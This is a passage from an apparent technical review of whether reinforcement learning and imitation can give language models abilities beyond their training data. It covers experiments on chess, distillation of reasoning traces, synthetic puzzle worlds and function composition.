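The counting argument is most convincing for arbitrary facts. RL will not teach a model the population of every town in France, because the model would have to guess each figure before a reward could confirm it. A model's knowledge of the world must come almost entirely from text. The argument also explains why RL needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and why it takes more compute as tasks get longer.

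But the limit of 1 bit applies to rewards that record only success or failure, and developers can get around it. Ord notes that a score for partial success carries more information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. AlphaZero learned from much richer signals than wins and losses. At each move, it searched possible continuations, and its network learned to predict how strongly the search favoured each option.

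RL could add important abilities even though it supplies little information per attempt, because those abilities may take few bits to describe. A 500-line program can implement a complete learning algorithm in perhaps 20 kilobytes, or 160,000 bits. Ten million attempts at half a bit each would supply 5 million bits. If a better way of working through problems is about as complex as that program, RL supplies more than enough information to specify it. Some people also think RL has changed models little because their reasoning is still legible. That evidence is independent of the bit count and is discussed in a later section.

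Ord suspects that because RL supplies little information, it can make models very capable in the areas that developers train on but adds little ability beyond them. He points to DeepMind's early game-playing agents as a precedent. They became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining on text about a wide range of subjects, by contrast, gave models many abilities that their developers hadn't planned.

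This may be right, but it doesn't follow from the count, because a few bits can have narrow or very wide effects. Learning the trick to one type of integral helps only with those integrals, while a habit of checking each result before going on takes no more bits to describe and could help with almost any long task.

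## Experiments on whether imitators can surpass their teachers

A perfect imitator of one person makes the same mistakes as that person, just as often. But most training text comes from many people, who make different mistakes, so a model that learns only by imitation might do better than every one of them.

### Chess models trained on weak players

The first clear test used chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 50 million parameters on games from the chess server lichess.org. The models learned to predict each game's written moves one character at a time, without access to a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. It then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five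 tries.

The results depended on the sampling temperature, a setting $\tau$ that the user chooses after training. It changes the model's probability $p_i$ for each option to

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. As the temperature falls towards zero, it almost always picks its most likely option.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give a rating of about 1450 for the model capped at 1000, but even that is a large gain, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them.

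Zhang and colleagues also had Stockfish judge the moves of the model capped at 1000 in positions from 100 games.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice | Share among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was about two percentage points, but it was uneven and exceeded five points in some positions. This unevenness may explain how such a small average gain could add hundreds of rating points. A weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder loses the game, so avoiding a few blunders can matter more than slightly improving every move.

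### Why low temperature helps, and when it doesn't

At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays like the average of the players it learned from, so it can't outperform the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among six worse ones. The model learns a probability of 40% for the best move and 10% for each of the others. It plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and 98% of the time at 0.25. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, and at 0.001 the model plays the best move every time, even if no player in the data is that reliable.

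Sampling at a low temperature acts like a vote among the players the model imitates, so it fails when the most common move is a mistake. If half the players take a pawn offered as a trap and only 30% find the right reply, the model will take the pawn almost every time. It would do better at a temperature of 1, where it would find the right reply about 30% of the time.

Voting also gains little when the voters are too alike, which is how Zhang and colleagues explain the result for the model capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the cap rose, but these were mostly openings and endgames, and there were only three caps. A network this small that is not shown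 the board may also level off at about 1500 whatever data it is trained on. That would explain equally well why the other two models stopped there too.

### Three ways to beat the best expert

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the idea beyond voting. They built a large web of facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have learned them in pretraining. Simulated experts, each with some correct and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. The researchers trained a language model on these paragraphs and tested it on the true facts.

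A model can surpass the experts it imitates when their errors cancel out, as in chess, but this requires the errors to be independent. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct versions of a random 20% of the facts and false versions of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

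**Choosing the right expert.** Here each expert knows a different field, and the condition is that people write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. A model that copies their mixture can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

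Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field and 20% of the text about the other's, a model that imitates the text and samples at a temperature of 1 scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or 74%. If each wrote half the text about both fields, the model scores 50%, the same as they do. People who know the subject probably write most of the text about contract law or kidney disease, but probably not most of the text about subjects on which everyone has an opinion.

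In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts kept to their own fields. The false beliefs substituted one name for another, so some of this gain may have come from errors cancelling out.

**Combining knowledge.** One expert may know which town a painter comes from, and another which river runs through that town, but neither can say which river runs through the painter's home town. To answer, a model trained on both experts must have learned that facts can be chained, and its data must contain examples of chaining. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's field. They then tested it on two-step questions that crossed fields.

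The model answered 34% of the two-step questions correctly. Shortcuts, such as naming the most frequent answer of the right type, would score 20%. The model knew nearly all the single facts but usually failed to combine them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Describing the single facts in more varied words raised it to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that once the model has named the town, a single expert could answer the remaining question. The largest improvement therefore came from splitting up the problem so that the model didn't have to combine the facts in a single step.

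Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover skill discovery, in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources had. Writing about chess, Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions human experts could not have devised.

### Learning ChatGPT's manner

Imitators can also fall far short of a teacher while appearing to match it. In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported nearly equal quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's text, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Paid raters who didn't know which model wrote each answer judged about 70% of the imitation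 model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The same training did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and sometimes lowered them. *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), a thesis by one of the study's co-authors, adds results for summarising news articles. In the table below, factual questions are scored by the percentage correct, and summaries by how many words they share with a reference summary.

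| Model | Training on ChatGPT's text | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| | Broad conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| | Examples of the task | 22 | 29.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| | Broad conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| | Examples of the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could see the layout and tone but not the errors.

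Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training and the form of the tests. They also cite the argument, covered in an earlier section, that demonstrations of facts a model doesn't know teach it to guess. They conclude more broadly that a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use them.

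Narrow imitation worked much better. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs closed more than half of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT on factual questions. Snell later took models saved at various points during pretraining and fine-tuned them on school mathematics and general-knowledge tests. Fine-tuning produced above-chance results in models too weak to achieve them from a few examples in the prompt. Without it, reaching that level would have required over 90 times as much pretraining computation. The 2023 result is therefore strong evidence that a whole assistant can't be copied cheaply, but much weaker evidence about copying one skill.

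### Copying the working as well as the answer

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were mostly finished text. From 2025, developers could train on long reasoning traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1, which include false starts, checks and changes of approach. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 such traces. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition of 30 hard mathematics problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. A change of tone can't explain this gain, because the answers were checked for correctness.

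Researchers trained the same model on damaged versions of 4,618 traces from another reasoning model, QwQ, to find out which parts of a trace mattered.

| Traces used for training | Average score on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Undamaged, with correct answers | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
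| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |

Shuffling the steps removed the entire gain, while wrong answers lowered the score by only about three points. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to organise a long attempt, and that the content of individual steps mattered little. This is convincing for a model that already knew the mathematics, but it doesn't show that wrong traces could teach mathematics to a model that didn't. Some content does have to make sense, since performance collapsed when every digit was random. Training on the written solutions alone left the model worse than before, which supports the earlier point that a finished proof leaves out much of what an imitator needs.

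*ReJump* (2025) compared distilled models with their teachers and with the original models before distillation, on competition mathematics and an arithmetic puzzle. The distilled models' individual solution attempts succeeded less often than those of the original models, but the distilled models still reached the right final answer more often because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before answering.

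Learning reasoning patterns may make a model more reliable without extending the range of problems it can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a student that learned such patterns without new mathematical knowledge improved from 60% to 68% on a standard test, but its success rate over many attempts did not rise. The paper concludes that distillation extends the range of solvable problems only when the teacher also supplies new knowledge. R1's full set of traces apparently supplied such knowledge, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

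### What still fails to transfer

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* that facts remain harder to pass on than reasoning, using students with a billion parameters. The students learned both to predict the next token in the text and to match a teacher's probabilities for each token. When students started from random parameters, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and recall. In mid-training, it improved reasoning, but students learned facts more slowly than with ordinary next-token prediction.

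This happens because the facts left to learn by then are mostly ones the teacher is unsure about. He and colleagues sorted facts by how sure the teacher was. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was surest, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least sure. On the remaining facts, the teacher spreads its probability over many answers, so copying it pushes the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as the text alone would. They then used the teacher only for tokens on which it was confident. Reasoning scores were 71% higher than with ordinary prediction, and factual recall was only one percentage point lower.

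*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports a similar result for finished models. Those that learned to reason through distillation alone made up facts more often than comparable models without reasoning training. Models trained by RL alone did too, so imitation is not the only possible cause. Models that had both kinds of training tended to make up facts less often.

Students may also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when length is useful. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared how much models wrote on each problem with how long people took to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for six students distilled from it, and 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same sizes and families as the students. The students were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models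 (90.0% against 85.7%) but used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu and colleagues conclude that models learn how much effort a problem needs from RL and not from imitation. Their comparison does not establish this, because they tested no small model that had learned long reasoning through RL. R1 is also far larger than its students, and size alone might explain part of the difference.

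A student model's size affects whether it can use a correct demonstration. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and let them finish it. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and a model with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. On the half of the solutions that the smaller model had the most trouble with, the rates were 48.0% and 84.8%.

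### Students that outscore their teachers

Distilled students sometimes beat their teacher on a test. The student that learned from 4,618 undamaged QwQ traces averaged 66.3% on the four mathematics tests, while QwQ itself averaged 64.2%. But this lead means very little, because most of it came from three extra problems on two short competitions, and scores on such short tests can swing by more than that. On one of the two, which had only 40 problems, QwQ scored 75%, while students trained on the same 17,000 QwQ traces scored 70% when training adjusted all the parameters and 90% when it adjusted a small added set.

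Even when a student reliably beats its teacher, imitation may not be the reason. In Hu and colleagues' tests, all six students beat R1 on arithmetic word problems, where R1 scored 94.2%. So did five of the six ordinary comparison models, which had not learned from R1's traces. The students probably acquired this skill in their own pretraining.

The chess and knowledge experiments avoid this difficulty because the skill came from the training data. But they compare the imitator only with its best single source, which is a fairly low bar. If voting explains the chess result, a committee of the same 1000-rated players, voting on every move, would also have beaten its best member. Only the result on the two-step questions exceeded what the experts could have done by voting or by passing each question to a specialist, and they could have answered even those questions by talking to each other.

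Imitation can therefore make a model more reliable than any one of its sources and competent in more fields, and the model can sometimes combine facts spread across its sources. These experiments leave open whether imitation can take a model past what its sources could achieve together. They also leave open how much a model could gain by imitating the best performers in a field, since the gain in chess had already vanished at a rating cap of 1500, about a thousand points below a typical grandmaster.

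## Experiments in which all the training data is known

When a large model solves a new kind of problem after RL, it is very hard to show that the solution was missing from its pretraining data. The data contain trillions of tokens, developers rarely publish them, and a search could miss a method that is described in different words. Repeated failures by the base model don't prove it was missing either, as the section on reward theory explained. Some researchers avoid the problem by inventing a small world, writing all the training text for it, and training a small model on that text from scratch. They then know which behaviours the model was trained on before RL and how often each appeared, and they can change the text and run the experiment again.

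### A key that stops working

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a text puzzle. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie next to it. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In some games the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. The game answers every failed attempt with the word "nothing", so a player whose key fails can't tell bad luck from a changed lock. The game has 39 such rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the researchers tested the models on nine.

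Suppose the lock has changed in 5% of games. After the key has failed $k$ times, the probability that this lock has changed is, by Bayes' rule,

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The hammer works with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so if only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds 0.44. An ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

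Models with 10.7 million parameters trained on transcripts of 9 million games played by a program. After k failures, the program switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. After two failures it switched 57% of the time, although switching every time would have won more games. The models learned almost the same probabilities, giving the hammer 22% after one failure and 56% after two. RL then rewarded them for leaving the room within a limited number of moves, and these probabilities changed to 10% and 77%. For obstacles whose rule changes in 30% of games, switching after a single failure is already the better choice, and the probability of the hammer after one failure rose from 67% to 84%.

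RL moved the models towards the better choice, both when that was using the key and when it wasn't, and closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and an optimal player. It did this even though the key wins most of the games that earn a reward, which could have trained the models to keep using it when another choice was better. The models' probabilities became worse as estimates of whether the lock had changed, but the reward did not depend on those estimates.

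All of these models had seen plenty of early switches. To make them rare, the researchers had a second program play most of the games. This program switched only after the key had failed four times, which is too late to help in the RL games. By varying the mixture, they could control how often a switch after two failures appeared in the training text, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. Each RL run then made 102,400 attempts. When the switch appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. RL even reduced the small probability that the models gave the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the models hardly ever tried the hammer.

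In most runs, the model learned either everything or nothing. Across all levels of rarity, it learned to switch tools on all nine rules in 53 of 210 runs, on none in 138, and on only some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on other obstacles had apparently taught it a general rule, to try the other tool when the usual one keeps failing. Shared parameters thus carried the model beyond the actions it had tried, which the section on reward theory described as possible in principle.

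### Counting the groups that succeed

A group of attempts in GRPO can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated in advance how many such groups each run could expect. Let $q_i$ be the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at problem $i$, $N$ the number of attempts in a group, and $r$ the number of times the run presents each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

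$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big)$$

Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when $D$ was 10, about half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

Counting attempts instead of groups gives the wrong prediction. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs succeeded when the usual 102,400 attempts were divided into 25,600 groups of 4, but only 1 in 10 succeeded when they were divided into 400 groups of 256. This is because the lock has changed in 5% of problems, so the hammer works in only about 20 of the 400, and $D$ cannot go much above 20 however many attempts each problem gets. Presenting the same 400 problems eight times each creates new groups, and all 10 runs then succeeded.

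The count also explains most of the 90 failures as a lack of budget. Where the text showed the switch once in 232 decisions, the researchers tried again with four and eight times as many attempts. This time 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula implies that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it. Someone who had stopped at the original budget would have reported that RL cannot discover this action. Near the threshold, a single run could have supported either conclusion. Starting over doesn't fix bad luck, because it throws away the progress a run has already made. Splitting one budget into eight fresh runs cut the chance of at least one success from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

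The number 35 is specific to this game and training setup. Lowering the learning rate, for example, doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. The researchers repeated seven of their tests under twelve changes to the setup, and every time the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. But they failed to predict the threshold for a lower learning rate or a new model size from the other setups. So counting successful groups gives a good account of what RL learns from, but nobody can yet use the count to predict how much RL a different model will need.

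### Steps that pretraining never showed

In the key game, the wanted action always appeared somewhere in the training text. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tested whether RL can produce kinds of step that do not appear in the training text.

The experiment used a set of rules for rewriting letters. One rule replaces a with qs, another replaces q with nd, and another replaces s with iq, so a can grow into qs, then nds, then ndiq. Every rule also works in reverse. The researchers pretrained a model from scratch on random chains of steps, where each step applied one rule once. The RL task was to shrink a long word such as ndiq back to the single letter it came from. An attempt earned a reward if it had the right format and ended with the right letter, even if the steps in between broke the rules.

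Each attempt could use at most 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but each further level adds a step, so at difficulty 5 it is four steps too long. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at difficulty 1, three at difficulty 2, one at difficulty 3, and none at difficulties 4 and 5. It failed all 16,384 attempts at difficulty 4, so its average success rate there was probably below 1 in 5,000. After RL, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although RL had used no problems above difficulty 3.

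The model did this by taking legal shortcuts. If one rule shortens ae to c and another shortens bc to a, the model can turn bae into a in a single step. It also learned to shorten two separate parts of a word at once. The pretraining text contained neither kind of shortcut. RL first made the model better at ordinary steps. Shortcuts of the first kind began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered ordinary steps after about 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

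Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same problems and final-answer check. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and the RL-trained model overtook it, with the widest margin on the hardest problems. The copy also took many shortcuts, but most were illegal, meaning that no combination of rules justified them. An attempt that contains an illegal step can still reach the right letter, either by luck or in spite of that step. Rejection fine-tuning then trains the model to copy the whole attempt, including the illegal step.

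RL also reinforces that attempt, but it counts the failures in which the same step appeared. Take a group of $G$ attempts, of which $n$ succeed, and a step that occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, the push that GRPO gives to this step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, and an illegal step appears in one success and four failures. The push is the step's share of successes minus its share of failures, $1/2 - 4/6$, or about −0.17, so RL makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains on the one success that contains the step and discards the four failures that would have made it less likely.

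With unlimited attempts, this advantage would mostly disappear, because rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts is a simple form of RL (see the first section). But each group here had only four attempts, so copying a lucky success can reinforce a bad step before better successes outweigh it. Learning from the failures too corrects for the small sample. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the two methods as people actually run them, but weaker evidence that rewards contain something that selected successes lack.

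The pretraining text affected how many shortcuts RL produced, even though it contained none itself. In the standard text, shrinking steps often came in runs. The researchers also compared two other versions in which shrinking steps were about equally common, but one had more runs than the other. RL produced fewer shortcuts after pretraining on the version with fewer runs. The model seems to have needed to see several shrinking steps in a row during pretraining before RL could compress them.

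To test whether any of this holds in a larger model, they taught Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, using meaningless symbols for the gates. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fit within a limit of 128 tokens. It rarely solved circuits that required it to compress one, two, three or four lines, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 of these, respectively, within 16 attempts, and every success used at least one valid shortcut.

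In the test, the model correctly applied both shortcuts that RL training had required wherever it needed them, with new combinations of variable names. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also applied a similar shortcut that training never required. It never used a shortcut with a different structure, which replaces "(X and Y) or X" with X, in 11 opportunities. Qwen3-4B's pretraining data must have included a good deal of Boolean algebra, so these simplifications may not have been new to it. But the shortcut it never used is a standard textbook law, and its absence would be odd if RL had only brought out algebra learned in pretraining.

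### Composing functions

Training from scratch gives full control over the data but is practical only for small models. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead started from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and taught it 25 simple string operations, with names that don't describe them, such as func_16. One operation removes vowels and another doubles every character, so applying them in that order turns "tiger" into "ttggrr".

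The researchers taught the model each function separately, by rejection fine-tuning. They then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on nested problems built from functions that had not appeared in any nested training problem.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
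| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%. On problems with five, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts, as one would expect if it had learned something new rather than become more reliable. On problems with one or two functions, which the starting model could already solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased.

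The kinds of mistake changed as well. On three-function problems, the model that had practised pairs with RL never ignored the nesting, and its most common mistake was to get the output of one function wrong. Every other model ignored the nesting more than half the time, and often misread it when it did not.

The skill carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number using a few given numbers. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number problems. After RL on single and paired string functions, with no RL on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same RL but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

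This is strong evidence that RL can teach a model to use composition more widely. But composition wasn't new to Llama, which had been trained on huge amounts of code with nested function calls, so the only new material was the 25 functions. Abdulsalam and colleagues raise this objection, which is one reason they trained their first model from scratch.

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with next-token prediction on the model's own correct attempts at the same problems. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about what a model could learn from good demonstrations that somebody else supplied. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), supervised training on composed examples raised accuracy on chains of four string functions to about 40%, and RL after that raised it to about 50%. With RL but no supervised examples, accuracy stayed below 3%, even with twice the token budget.

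### When knowing the parts is not enough

Anqi Qu simplified the task further in *Primitives and Paths*. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying them in that order to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Qu taught three small pretrained models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. With 64 attempts per problem, none of the models then solved any of 150 problems that mixed two to four operations. Other copies of the models also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed problems before RL. The figures below are for single attempts.

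| Model | Worked examples of mixed problems | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| | 300 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |
| | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% |

Without worked examples, RL did not improve the two Qwen models, but it improved Gemma a great deal. Qu found a likely reason in the training logs. Before RL, Gemma had solved none of the test problems, but it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were apparently enough to start from. The runs lasted only 150 updates, so the Qwen models might also have improved with more training, as the models in the key game did.

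The table also shows that plain imitation can work well. Gemma went from 0% to 96% with 300 examples and no RL. Next-token prediction can therefore teach composition. Rejection fine-tuning probably did badly in Yuan and colleagues' experiment because the model had few good attempts of its own to copy.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a similar result with modular arithmetic on relabelled digits. Their model had learned to solve single problems of up to five steps. RL on chains of three to five linked problems did not help unless supervised training had included some chains of two. When it had, RL extended the skill to the longer chains.

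Qu and colleagues point out that this result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding, but the models differed before RL began. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so RL on pairs had plenty of successes to reinforce, whereas Qu's Qwen models had none. The outcome seems to have depended on whether complete solutions turned up during training, which is the empirical counterpart of the coverage condition in RL theory.

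Mastery of the separate operations was a poorer guide. Qu trained some models on the first operation alone and then on 300 mixed examples, so the second operation appeared only inside longer problems. After RL, these models solved between 17% and 40% of mixed problems but still almost always failed at the second operation by itself. A test of separate skills would have missed their ability to use it in longer problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on composed tasks also improves the separate skills, but that RL on separate skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

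Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues separates choosing a method from inventing one. It uses two types of problem, one suited to working forwards and the other to working backwards, though either method can in principle solve both. A model trained on demonstrations that used the two methods at random solved 47% of problems longer than those in the demonstrations. RL raised this to 96%. The model learned which method to use on each type within about 40 updates, then kept getting better at carrying the methods out. A model trained only on forward solutions went from 57% to 58% with RL. It never developed the backward method, which would have solved most of the problems it still failed.

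The difficulty of the RL problems also mattered. When RL used problems no longer than those in the demonstrations, the model that knew both methods reached only 60% on longer problems. It had begun to choose better between the methods, but had not improved at carrying out either one over more steps.

### The edge of competence

The most complete experiment on how the training stages interact is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct. They then trained the models with RL on problems from one of several difficulty ranges.

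On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised the success rate with one attempt but not with 128 (pass@128), because the pretrained model could already solve nearly all of them in 128 attempts. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 percentage points when the model practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model had almost never solved. RL on problems well inside the pretraining range, or far beyond it, did not bring such gains. The researchers call the useful range the edge of the model's competence, and recommend choosing problems that the model fails in one attempt but solves when given many.

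A second experiment varied the story around the arithmetic, for example animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In the pretraining text, one kind of story had problems with up to 20 operations, while another had only the simplest problems, with two operations. RL then used both kinds equally. If the second kind made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to carry the longer calculations over to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The researchers call this sparse exposure, but 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens about one kind of story. Many specialised subjects may make up a much smaller share of a real pretraining corpus.

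They also divided a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For single attempts at problems of that length, the best split was 80% mid-training and 20% RL. For longer problems, it was better to spend most of the computing power on RL, but some mid-training still helped, and the combination beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points. Worked solutions are evidently an efficient way to teach a model what they contain, while RL is more useful for problems that go beyond them, provided that the model has some initial ability to solve them.

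A reward that checks only the final answer will also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue also rewarded correct intermediate steps, the success rate for single attempts at problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. The steps were easy to check because a program had generated every problem along with its correct steps. For most real problems, somebody would have to write such a check or train a model to do it.

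### From small worlds to large models

These experiments show that RL can do more than make a model's existing behaviours more frequent. The letter-rewriting model took kinds of step that its pretraining text did not contain, and the key-game model learned to use a tool in situations where it had never tried it. But the experiments don't support the idea that a model will find any behaviour that earns a reward. When complete solutions were too rare for the budget, RL either did not improve the models or made the rare behaviour even rarer.

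None of these models learned a basic operation from reward alone; they learned the operations they used by imitation. Qu's models that knew only one of the two operations, and had seen no mixed examples, still scored zero after RL. AlphaZero did learn from the rules alone, but every game of Go has a winner, even between two equally bad players, so it had wins to reinforce from the start. A model attempting a hard mathematical problem may have no successes to reinforce.

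The small worlds also make it unusually easy for one success to help with other problems. All 39 rules in the key game have the same form, so what the model learns from one chest applies to every other obstacle. The letter-rewriting rules are few, and every legal shortcut follows from them mechanically. In mathematics or programming, solving one problem may help much less with the next, and an automatic check may accept wrong solutions.

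Large models could have other advantages. Their training data covers almost every subject, so they are more likely to produce a rare success, and companies can pay for far more attempts than these researchers made. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to use their game with OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained model with public training checkpoints. Its final version won only 60% of ordinary games, and they could not run RL on it. Almost all its losses happened because it gave a command that the game did not accept. With a model that played well enough, researchers could test whether the count of successful groups still predicts what a model learns from RL, but the model's pretraining text would again leave some doubt about which behaviours were new.

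## Measurements of pretrained models before and after reinforcement learning

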